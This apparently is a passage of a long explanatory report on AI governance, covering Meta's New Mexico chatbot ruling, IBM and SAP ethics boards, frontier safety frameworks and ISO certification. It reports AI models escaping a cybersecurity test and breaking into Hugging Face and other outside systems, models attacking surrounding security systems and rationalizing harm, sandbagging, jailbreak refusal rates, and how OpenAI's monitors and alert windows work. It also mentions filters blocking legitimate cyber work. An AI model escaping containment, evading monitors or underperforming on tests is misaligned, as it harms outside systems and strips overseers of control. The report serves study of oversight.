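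*Former employees sue over Meta's alleged use of biased AI systems* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Meta then cut 10% of its total workforce in May 2026. It isn't clear how many reviewers lost their jobs in that round. Without knowing how many remain, or how many projects they see, outsiders can't judge whether Meta has kept enough people for the difficult cases. The layoffs suggest that Meta went ahead with large-scale automation, and they would make that automation hard to reverse quickly if the software missed something important.

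### What the courts ordered in 2026

The New Mexico lawsuit went to trial in February 2026. The jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. That part of the case concerned what Meta had told the public about the risks of its platforms, so the verdict did not address the chatbot rules.

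Chatbots came up in the second phase, before a judge. In the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on August 6, the judge noted that Meta had spent much of the case explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that people weren't using its chatbots as intended. The judge found that Meta should reasonably have expected such misuse.

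Meta must now prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. It must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. The order lasts five years, though that period can be paused during an appeal, and Meta must file public progress reports twice a year. The New Mexico Department of Justice puts the total award at $942 million, including money to repair the harm.

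The rule that Meta's approvers got wrong is now a public court order in one state. The order is stricter than a line in a training manual because it requires Meta to prevent the conversations, whatever its internal standards permit. To do that, Meta has to know which users are under 18. If it believes a user is under 18 but can't estimate their exact age, it must treat them as a minor until they prove otherwise. A 15-year-old whom Meta's systems mistake for an adult could still have these conversations.

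On August 26, a coalition of 51 attorneys general announced a proposed settlement in a larger case, which alleged that Meta designed Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use by children. The settlement is worth up to $17 billion over ten years and needs a court's approval. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), an independent auditor would get extensive access to Meta's information and could take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Meta said it had worked with the attorneys general to "set a new industry standard", as reported in PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

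An auditor with that access could learn a lot about how Meta reviews features for teenagers, including how often the software makes mistakes. The terms California announced cover time limits, notifications, age checks and image filters but don't mention chatbots.

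## IBM and SAP: review by an ethics board

IBM and SAP, two large suppliers of business software, each take their hardest cases to a standing committee of senior staff, whereas Meta wants software to make most of its decisions about risk. The committee members are senior enough to turn down a lucrative project, but they also have other jobs, so more junior staff decide which cases they see.

### IBM's board and its focal points

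IBM formed its AI Ethics Board in 2019, and IBM now calls it the Responsible Technology Board. In a report on the board's first five years, IBM (2024) describes three levels of review:

- The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of IBM's most senior leaders, oversees the board. It also helps set the company's tolerance for risk, according to IBM.
- The board reviews difficult cases. In 2024, its co-chairs were IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and its global leader for AI ethics, and its members included a researcher, a policy specialist and the manager in charge of data and AI products.
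- "AI Ethics Focal Points" are the local contacts in each business unit, who screen projects.

A focal point considers what data a project uses, who will use the technology and where, and whether someone could later use it for a second, harmful purpose. For example, software that counts shoppers in a store might also record how long the staff spend on their breaks. The focal point deals with the risks of ordinary projects and forwards other projects to the board "as necessary".

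That phrase leaves a lot to one person's judgment. IBM's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* describes two aids: a list of use cases that need the board's approval, and lessons from cases the board has already reviewed. If a project is on the list, the focal point doesn't have to decide whether it is serious enough. But someone still has to recognize that the project matches an entry, and IBM's five-year report doesn't include the list.

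It is unclear whether the board makes decisions or only gives advice. IBM originally committed to creating a board to "discuss, advise and guide", according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. By 2024, its mission was "governance and decision-making", but board member Christina Shim later told Technology Magazine (2025) about robust discussions of "the recommendations that we put forward". The approval list suggests that the board can refuse at least some projects. IBM's report doesn't explain what happens if a business unit objects, or whether the Policy Advisory Committee can overrule the board.

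The World Economic Forum has published a case study of IBM's approach, written jointly with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. It is part of a series on organizations that have made "meaningful contributions and progress" in technology ethics, according to the center's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible ethical AI*. The case study therefore describes a company chosen as a good example and is not an audit.

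### A board with few public decisions

In IBM's five-year report, the chapter on the board's influence covers the board's papers on generative AI and human oversight, ethics training for more than 600 suppliers, and a co-chair's testimony to the US Senate. IBM also sells software that includes a catalog of over 60 AI risks based on one of the board's papers. But the chapter doesn't describe any project that the board refused or changed.

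IBM's best-known refusal came in June 2020, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of the US Congress in a letter that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. The board was about a year old at the time. IBM doesn't mention the episode in its five-year report, so it is unclear from the report whether the board made the decision, advised on it or only heard about it afterward. The omission suggests that the board may not have played a large part.

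### What SAP rules out

SAP founded its AI Ethics Steering Committee in the summer of 2018, according to Guido Wagner, an architect at the company. SAP's AI ethics policy followed in January 2022.

The current version of the policy, SAP (2026), took effect on June 15, 2026 and is public. The first version covered only AI that SAP developed. The new one also covers suppliers' AI that SAP builds into its products, resells or uses internally.

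The policy has seven "red lines". SAP's staff must not develop, deploy, sell or use AI:

- for surveillance that targets individuals or groups, whether through biometrics (including facial and emotion recognition) or other identifiable features
- for discrimination
- to identify people in data that someone has already anonymized
- that is designed to harm users or other people it affects
- to deceive or unfairly manipulate people
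- to undermine public debate or elections
- to judge people morally by their social behavior, as in social scoring.

These rules are stricter in one important way than the earlier ones. The *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz, Welsch and Wieczorek, 2023) prohibited surveillance whose purpose was to disregard or abuse people's rights, and hardly any sales team would describe its own project that way. The new wording doesn't depend on such a purpose, so it is much harder to argue that a project is exempt.

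SAP has also dropped its red line on environmental harm. This was the third category in the 2023 handbook, and it allowed "minimum to no explicit damage to the environment". Read literally, this could have ruled out a lot of energy-intensive AI. Sustainability is still one of the policy's ten principles, but damage to the environment no longer stops a project automatically.

Some of the remaining terms are open to interpretation. For instance, it isn't obvious whether a camera that checks warehouse workers for helmets "targets" them. Still, SAP's staff can point to a public list of things the company won't build, as Google's staff could until 2025.

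### How SAP sorts the rest

A use case that doesn't cross a red line is classed as either high-risk or standard, based on questions in the 2023 handbook, and high-risk cases go to the steering committee. SAP has since revised the process. The May 2026 edition, Lombana Diaz and Welsch (2026), *SAP AI Ethics Handbook*, requires every use case to go through an impact assessment at the start of development. But the main criteria seem to have lasted, since an SAP training course still gives personal data, automated decisions and critical sectors as examples of what makes a case high-risk.

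In an invented example, a team wants to add a tool to SAP's HR software that predicts which employees will resign within six months and gives each manager a list of names. The first plan includes analyzing people's faces on video calls for signs of unhappiness.

The team would have to drop the video analysis because the 2026 policy's ban on surveillance includes emotion recognition. The rest of the tool is harder to classify. The team might say that it helps managers keep good staff, while an employee on the list might call it surveillance that targets individuals. If the team concludes that the policy doesn't prohibit the tool, it then answers the five questions from the 2023 handbook.

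| Question | Answer for the invented tool |
|---|---|
| Does it process personal data? | Yes: the pay, length of service and absences of named employees |
| Does it process sensitive data, such as religion or biometrics? | Possibly: a pattern of absences could reveal an illness |
| Does it make decisions fully or partly automatically? | Arguably not: it gives managers a prediction, and SAP excludes recommender systems |
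| Could it harm people's wellbeing or restrict their rights? | Yes: a manager might deny a promotion to someone the tool expects to leave |
| Does it belong to a high-risk area, such as HR, healthcare or law enforcement? | Yes: HR |

A single "yes" makes a case high-risk, so the tool goes to the steering committee. The third answer shows why several questions help. A manager who trusts the list may treat it as a decision, but the team could use the exemption for recommender systems to say that no automated decision takes place.

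### What the team hands in

In the handbook's example, a team working on SAP's HR software discusses the red lines and other risks before it builds a prototype. It then fills in a risk assessment template and sends it to the AI Ethics Office, which coordinates the reviews. SAP's *Fairness, Transparency, and Human Involvement* adds that product teams must declare how each use case complies with the policy.

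For the resignation tool, the team would also have to define how much the system may decide on its own and choose a form of human oversight. Under SAP's categories, people can be able to intervene in every decision, monitor the system as it runs, or decide whether and when to use it. The team would later document its data, its testing methods, and the system's accuracy and limitations.

The employees would benefit particularly from the requirement that people profiled by a system must be able to find out on request, as far as possible, which group they were placed in and why, in enough detail to challenge a decision. An employee who knew the tool existed could find out, for example, that it had marked them as likely to leave because of a run of sick days.

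SAP's 2023 handbook is weaker on results. It tells teams to test for unbiased output with a "fairness function" where feasible, but doesn't require them to set a numerical target. Microsoft's 2022 Standard at least requires teams to set their own fairness targets.

In the handbook's example, user feedback a year after the launch shows that the predictions need to be more accurate, so the developers retrain the model with two new parameters and check it for bias. They don't go back to the committee in the example. The committee would probably want to know if the resignation tool had new parameters such as an employee's age and number of children.

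### Who has the last word at SAP

SAP's *Responsible AI* page names the 11 members of the company's steering committee. They include the data protection officer, the chief audit executive, the heads of sustainability and quality management, the global head of AI, and the chief revenue officer for SAP Business AI.

When an ethics committee includes someone responsible for AI revenue, a refusal carries more weight inside the company if that person agreed to it, because sales staff can't easily claim that the committee didn't understand the business. The risk is that the same person will argue for every big deal. SAP's page doesn't include the voting rules, so outsiders can't tell whether one member could block a project, as at Google Cloud's old committee for custom AI, or whether the others could outvote that member.

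SAP's descriptions of the committee's power also vary. In its summary of an earlier handbook, the company wrote that the committee would "recommend" further action on high-risk cases. According to the training course, the committee "approves" them, and a case may be escalated or stopped.

The first version of the policy, SAP (2022), is clearer about disputes. If the committee and a business unit couldn't agree, the committee prepared the case for the Sustainability Council, a group of senior leaders from across the company. The council could make a recommendation to SAP's Executive Board, which had to decide, if necessary, whether to allow the use.

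Under those rules, the committee didn't have an absolute veto. A business unit could contest the committee's decision, but it would have to defend its project to the company's top executives. This is better than leaving open who has the final say, as Microsoft does in its public descriptions of Sensitive Use reviews. It also means that an ethics decision is ultimately a business decision made by those executives.

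SAP also has an external advisory panel. Its experts give independent feedback, but SAP doesn't describe any role for them in deciding individual cases.

### Too many cases for a committee

SAP's criteria for high-risk AI are broad. Under the 2023 rules, an expenses tool that reads an employee's name on a receipt would count as high-risk because it processes personal data. For a time, SAP also treated every use of generative AI as high-risk, because of problems such as invented answers, bias and uncertain copyright law. Since SAP sells HR and finance software and adds generative AI to it, it could end up with very few standard cases. Microsoft's triggers for central review depend more on how serious the consequences could be.

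Broad criteria are safer than narrow ones if someone has time to read the cases. A committee of executives that met for two hours a month and spent 20 minutes on each case could hear 72 cases a year, about a sixth of what Microsoft's full-time Sensitive Uses team handled in the year to June 2026. With more cases, it would have to meet more often, approve some without much discussion or let its staff settle some. SAP says use cases go through "several review steps" depending on their risk, so the AI Ethics Office probably settles many of them.

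Neither IBM's five-year report nor SAP's Responsible AI page gives the number of cases its committee has reviewed, refused or sent back for changes, so outsiders can't tell whether these committees hear a few cases a year or hundreds. Microsoft publishes a total for its own reviews.

Cases that never reach the committee are a bigger worry. SAP's AI Ethics organization checks the classification of use cases, but SAP's summary lists this check as a step for high-risk cases, where it would catch a team that had overrated its project's risk. It is less clear how closely anyone checks a project that its own team has called standard. If the team behind the resignation tool described it as "workforce planning" with anonymized data and didn't mention the lists of names, someone at the AI Ethics Office would need to know the product well to spot the problem. IBM's focal points are more likely to have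 that knowledge, but like Microsoft's champions, they may be less independent of the teams they screen.

SAP has one safeguard that doesn't depend on the product team. Under the 2026 handbook, anyone affected by an AI system, inside or outside the company, can report concerns anonymously through a tool called SpeakOut. Such a report could alert the reviewers to a misclassified product after launch.

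## Frontier safety frameworks: tiers based on what a model can do

Frontier safety frameworks sort models by their most dangerous abilities, regardless of what customers use them for. SAP, by contrast, would send a resignation-prediction tool to its ethics committee because the tool is used in HR.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in force since July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in August 2026, but the new version doesn't appear to be out yet. Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025 and updated it a year later. The details differ a lot, but all four companies take roughly the same steps: they name a risk, set a threshold, test the model, add safeguards, decide on release and report.

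### From a named risk to a public report

OpenAI tracks three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A hiring tool that unfairly rejected older women would fail several of these tests, since employers discriminated long before AI and a court can order compensation.

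Developers then decide how much ability is too much. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons if it gives meaningful help to someone with only basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so a model can reach the threshold even if it is only slightly more dangerous than last year's.

Some thresholds are much harder to pin down. A model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automating research in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or the pace of AI progress could double, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. In Anthropic's example, a year of normal progress combines three times the computing power with three times the efficiency, which advances models by a factor of 9. Doubling the pace means making two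 years of that progress in one, which is a factor of 81 rather than 18. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Testers then have to get the best performance they can out of the model, because an attacker will. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best attempt. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts may look fairly harmless, but given ten independent attempts, it will succeed at least once about 89% of the time. Anthropic thought the omissions were unlikely to have caused a serious underestimate, and it began tracking such gaps. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In its framework, OpenAI tells testers to find a way around this or assume the highest plausible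 score.

Even good tests may not show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling out the threshold required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it wouldn't have to rely on those judgments alone.

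If a model crosses a threshold, the developer must add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, security that makes the model hard to steal, and monitoring in case the model does something nobody asked for. Anthropic filters requests related to chemical and biological weapons, with exemptions for trusted users, and pays outsiders to look for ways around the filters.

Someone then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company publishes some information about that decision. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It has to submit a report to outside reviewers only if the report covers a model past the research threshold and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. The Trust is separate from Anthropic's management and chooses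 some of the company's directors. It must also approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company.

### Four approaches to cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are a good case for comparing the frameworks because they were the first risk for which OpenAI placed a model in its top tier. The table's threshold wording for Google DeepMind and Microsoft comes from the 2025 versions of their frameworks.

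| Developer | Threshold | Required safeguards | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws. Critical: does this against many hardened systems without human help, or invents and carries out new attacks from a broad goal | High: security controls, plus protection against misuse before release. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. A board committee oversees the decisions |
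| Anthropic | None in the Responsible Scaling Policy | None in that policy, but Anthropic's public models block most cyber work | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve Risk Reports. In some cases the board and the Trust must also approve |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Stronger security for the model and a documented safety case | An internal governance body |
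| Microsoft | Significant help for someone planning highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Further review and safeguards before release | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |

OpenAI's Critical threshold is the easiest to test. It covers "zero-day exploits", working attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a tester can check whether a model has produced one. Google DeepMind's threshold requires a forecast as well as a test, because expected harm depends on who the attackers are and how well their targets defend themselves. Microsoft's depends largely on what counts as "significant". The vaguer thresholds may be closer to what people care about, but they give a company more room to conclude that its model falls just short.

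Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, even though its Mythos models are known for their hacking abilities. The company covers cyber offense in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet a California law. It wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and it handles legal requirements in other documents.

Anthropic does restrict this ability in practice. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes "conservative" safeguards on public models that block most cybersecurity work, including some legitimate work. Security professionals who pass a check can apply for one of three levels of wider access. These controls may well be as strict as OpenAI's. But the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't commit Anthropic to having them once a model reaches a certain capability level, so Anthropic could relax them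 without changing the policy.

All four developers leave release decisions to their own people. OpenAI's leaders may reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power than an adviser because he or she shares the final decision with the chief executive, but the policy doesn't explain what happens if they disagree. A review of Google's latest version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tougher security standard but calls the new governance section "thin" and notes that outsiders can do little to hold the company to account.

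### Astra and the order to halt

OpenAI's Critical tier was untested until August 7, 2026, when the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level.

In this situation, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text sets out what a High standard involves but leaves the Critical one for later, so OpenAI had to work out the Critical standard when it already had the model.

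OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. It had also paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Smaller-scale work continued. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch on September 3, which was 27 days after the first warning.

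Whether this counts as a halt depends on how strictly one reads the rule. OpenAI can argue that it hadn't confirmed the rating until September, by which time the safeguards existed. It can also cite another passage in the framework, which requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development but doesn't mention halting. On a stricter reading, all work on Astra should have stopped on August 7. The framework doesn't explain what to do when a company can't rule out the Critical level but hasn't confirmed it, which is probably how most such cases will begin.

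The evidence for the rating comes from three tests. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks that exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on the new test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another assessment, Astra built a complete attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file.

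The results for the safeguards are harder to interpret. In tests where people used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier model. OpenAI relies on filters and account monitoring to catch the roughly one in twelve that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very difficult or impossible task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but the test was modeled on the last incident, and future incidents may be different.

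OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It doesn't say what refusal rate or test result would have made it delay the launch further. The rule did help slow a valuable project, but OpenAI both wrote the Critical standard and decided that it had met it.

### How the commitments changed

OpenAI had loosened the framework once before, in April 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that the company had previously promised not to release a model with more than a "medium" risk. Version 2 lets it release a model with High capabilities if the safeguards are sufficient. The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds. But the old rule required a score that others could compare with the limit, whereas version 2's "sufficiently minimize" standard leaves more to judgment.

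Experts disagreed about the revision. Some praised the clearer risk categories and the attention to models that evade safeguards. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said the new structure made more sense and welcomed the treatment of misaligned models inside the company as a risk. But it noted that the text didn't specify how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards, and concluded that the text "isn't much of a commitment". It also raised concerns about the cyber thresholds, more than a year before Astra.

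The companies have also made opposite changes to the risks they track. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Five months later, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that Google DeepMind was adding harmful manipulation to its own. Both decisions are defensible, since persuasion is hard to measure and could do enormous damage. But the same capabilities could trigger extra safeguards at one company and not at another.

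Anthropic made the biggest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. GovAI explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place in time.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers of AI that can automate research be able to show that even a top-tier state couldn't steal the model and use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

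Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This argument is serious, because a pause by one company out of five might slow the field by only a few months. But the other four can make the same argument, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". GovAI also raised the concern that other developers would weaken their commitments too.

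The old promise was never as firm as it looked, because Anthropic could always rewrite it. In May 2025, version 2.2 of its policy removed the requirement that the next level of security stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company activated that level for the first time and had to meet the narrowed requirement. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that people were more likely to misuse the model by tricking it than by stealing it, and that few employees would be able to steal it anyway.

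In place of the pause, Anthropic has a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around Anthropic's biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A goal like this gives staff something definite to achieve, and readers can see if Anthropic lowers it, but missing it doesn't stop a release.

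Some of the changes made the policy stricter. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and since July, Anthropic has had to disclose where it has removed text from the public version. But the July update also reduced the number of employees who must get the full report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200, so fewer people can now spot a misleading omission. Anthropic said some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

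### What happens if a competitor moves first

OpenAI's framework lets the company "adjust" its requirements, and so weaken its safeguards, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025).

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for such an adjustment. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was making the adjustment, and check that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

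The reasoning is that if anyone can already get help with an attack from a competitor's model, OpenAI's filters do little to prevent attacks and mostly inconvenience honest users. But a second model can still add to the danger, because it may be better at the task or easier to use, and an attacker who gets stuck with one model can try the other. The promise to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's also offers limited protection. If two companies both had such a clause, each could keep lowering its safeguards to just above the other's without ever having to stop.

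Anthropic's clauses mostly work in the other direction, by specifying when a competitor's conduct obliges it to be more careful:

- If Anthropic has a model past the research threshold, or soon will, and clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
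- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

The list doesn't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are closely matched and some have good safeguards while others' safeguards are unclear. Neither of the first two clauses would then apply, so Anthropic would have no duty to delay.

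If Anthropic goes ahead largely because its models add little to the danger that others already create, the main protection is procedural. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, which must also describe how Anthropic's safeguards compare with competitors' and what the company has done to warn the public. This is better than OpenAI's clause in one respect, because people other than the executives who want the release have to agree to the reasoning.

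Google DeepMind ties its safeguards to rivals less closely than either company does, but it notes that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them widely, according to ConductAtlas.

### Models that nobody outside can use yet

By the time a model reaches a launch review, employees may have used it for months to write code, run experiments and help build its successor.

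*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer on internal deployment by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, addresses this gap. It warns that developers could use highly capable models internally with far less scrutiny than a public product gets. A misaligned model might interfere with research it was helping with, or a small group might gain enormous power from a model that nobody else knew about. The primer recommends that frameworks explicitly cover internal use, with rules on who may use a model and for what, and that companies share some information with governments.

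This has since become ordinary. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, which it calls Model 1 and Model 2. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that staff were using Model 2, the more capable one, heavily to write software and automate engineering work.

The frameworks cover some internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can do advanced AI research. Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and expects it to apply first to systems that AI companies use themselves. Its *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment.

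Anthropic's disclosure rule has a weakness, however. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed publicly. The 30 days begin only when Anthropic itself makes that determination, and the model may already be in use by then, so outsiders can't object beforehand.

"Large-scale" also excludes a model that only a few researchers are testing, even though testing has proved dangerous. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models entered real outside systems during similar tests.

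To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, testers need to see everything it can do, so they turn off the safeguards that would make it refuse. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that its models were running with reduced safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks". The model therefore has fewer protections during the test used to decide which ones it needs. If a framework requires strong safeguards only after the result comes in, they will be too late for the test itself.

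### What the developers changed

OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents and its largest training runs, which it thought were the riskiest, but not the model that broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said it had underestimated what the model could do. Basing monitoring on estimates of a model's abilities fails in this way because the models that most need monitoring include some that are more capable than anyone expected.

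According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now requires monitoring of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and of tests involving tools for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring of every use with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

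OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That is a large share, and it suggests that the company takes the problem seriously. The time limits are less reassuring. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. If staff take another 30 minutes to decide what to do, a model could have an hour before anyone stops it, which is a long time for software that can attack computers without human direction. Stronger isolation therefore matters at least as much as the alarms, and OpenAI now aims to ensure that one compromised program can't reach the internet or other internal networks by itself.

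By November, OpenAI was describing its safeguards separately for research, internal use and public release. *Managing frontier AI risk* starts with containing models during research, then adds alignment tests and close monitoring before discussing customers. OpenAI has promised to add its new safeguards to the Preparedness Framework. Until it does, much of what governs its internal testing is in announcements, which it can revise without the change log that a framework has.

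Anthropic blamed its incidents partly on poor operational security. A faulty setup at an outside testing provider had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identifies two problems with the models, which rationalized their actions and were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. The company planned an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models. It also raised its estimate, from "very low" to "low", of the risk that its models would tamper with an organization's systems or decisions.

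On November 30, Anthropic postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against unauthorized hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was prepared to wait longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not clearly require this delay. It lets Anthropic pause whenever the company thinks a pause is necessary, but it would also have allowed Anthropic to release the model on time.

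## Laws and certificates that let outsiders check the rules

Anthropic's six-week delay was voluntary, but since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and those that don't can be fined. Outsiders can check a company's rules in three other ways, each covering something different.

| Route | What outsiders check | Who sees the evidence | Maximum penalty |
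|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the company has a system for managing AI and uses it | An auditor whom the company pays | Loss of the certificate |
| EU AI Act | Whether procedures, tests and safeguards meet the law | Regulators and, for some products, an independent assessor | For most breaches, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Whether a developer published a framework and followed it | The public sees the framework, and the state also gets risk summaries | $1 million per violation |
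| Consumer-protection law | Whether a company's public statements were true | State lawyers with subpoenas, then a court | Varies by state, for example $2,500 per violation in California |

### What an ISO auditor looks at

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the policies, objectives and processes an organization has for developing or using AI responsibly, according to Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*. The standards body ISO doesn't issue certificates, so a company hires a certification firm. The firm's auditors read the company's policies, interview staff and check a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures.

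Microsoft 365 Copilot first received a certificate in March 2025, according to Bell's (2025) announcement, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*. The audit covers areas such as risk assessment, data management, human oversight and suppliers. In 2026, the auditor found no failures to meet the standard and suggested no improvements, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*.

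Between the two audits, Microsoft added Anthropic's models as an option, merged some review steps, and reserved senior oversight for higher-impact features. AI agents now help engineering teams with their assessments, but people make the final decisions. A clean result after so many changes is to Microsoft's credit, but it also suggests that the standard gives companies plenty of freedom in how they organize their reviews.

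The Polish technology site CentrumXP lists eight certified products: Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot, Copilot Studio, two versions of Dragon Copilot (one for radiologists), Copilot Health, Foundry, and Security Copilot. Bing isn't among them. Microsoft's overview page lists only Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, so a customer relying on a certificate should check which products it names.

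Microsoft says the certificate gives customers additional assurance that the company applies its Responsible AI Standard. That assurance matters more now that the public can't read the current Standard. An auditor has presumably seen at least some of the new rules, and customers can get the audit report through a Microsoft portal.

### A certified system and an unfair product

Suppose the team behind the hiring tool that missed its fairness target works under a management system certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor asks whether the team assessed the tool's impact, set a target, tested against it and recorded the result. The team did all of this, so it passes, even though the tool still shortlists 30% of one group and 24.5% of the other. The standard sets no maximum gap between groups, or maximum error rate for a medical chatbot.

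Auditors also see only part of the record. If 2% of a company's assessments had serious gaps and an auditor read 25 of them at random, the auditor would have only a 40% chance of finding at least one. An audit of procedures is also unlikely to catch a technical fault like the one that let attackers open files through Copilot without leaving a trace in the log.

The certificate covers Microsoft's work and not the customer's. Microsoft says customers who want their own use of Copilot certified must hire an assessor to examine their controls. An employer that used Copilot to rank job applicants couldn't cite Microsoft's certificate as evidence that the ranking was fair.

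A certificate is still worth having, because a company with no impact assessments or no record of who approved what should fail the audit, and the auditors come back every year.

### What the EU will require of a hiring tool

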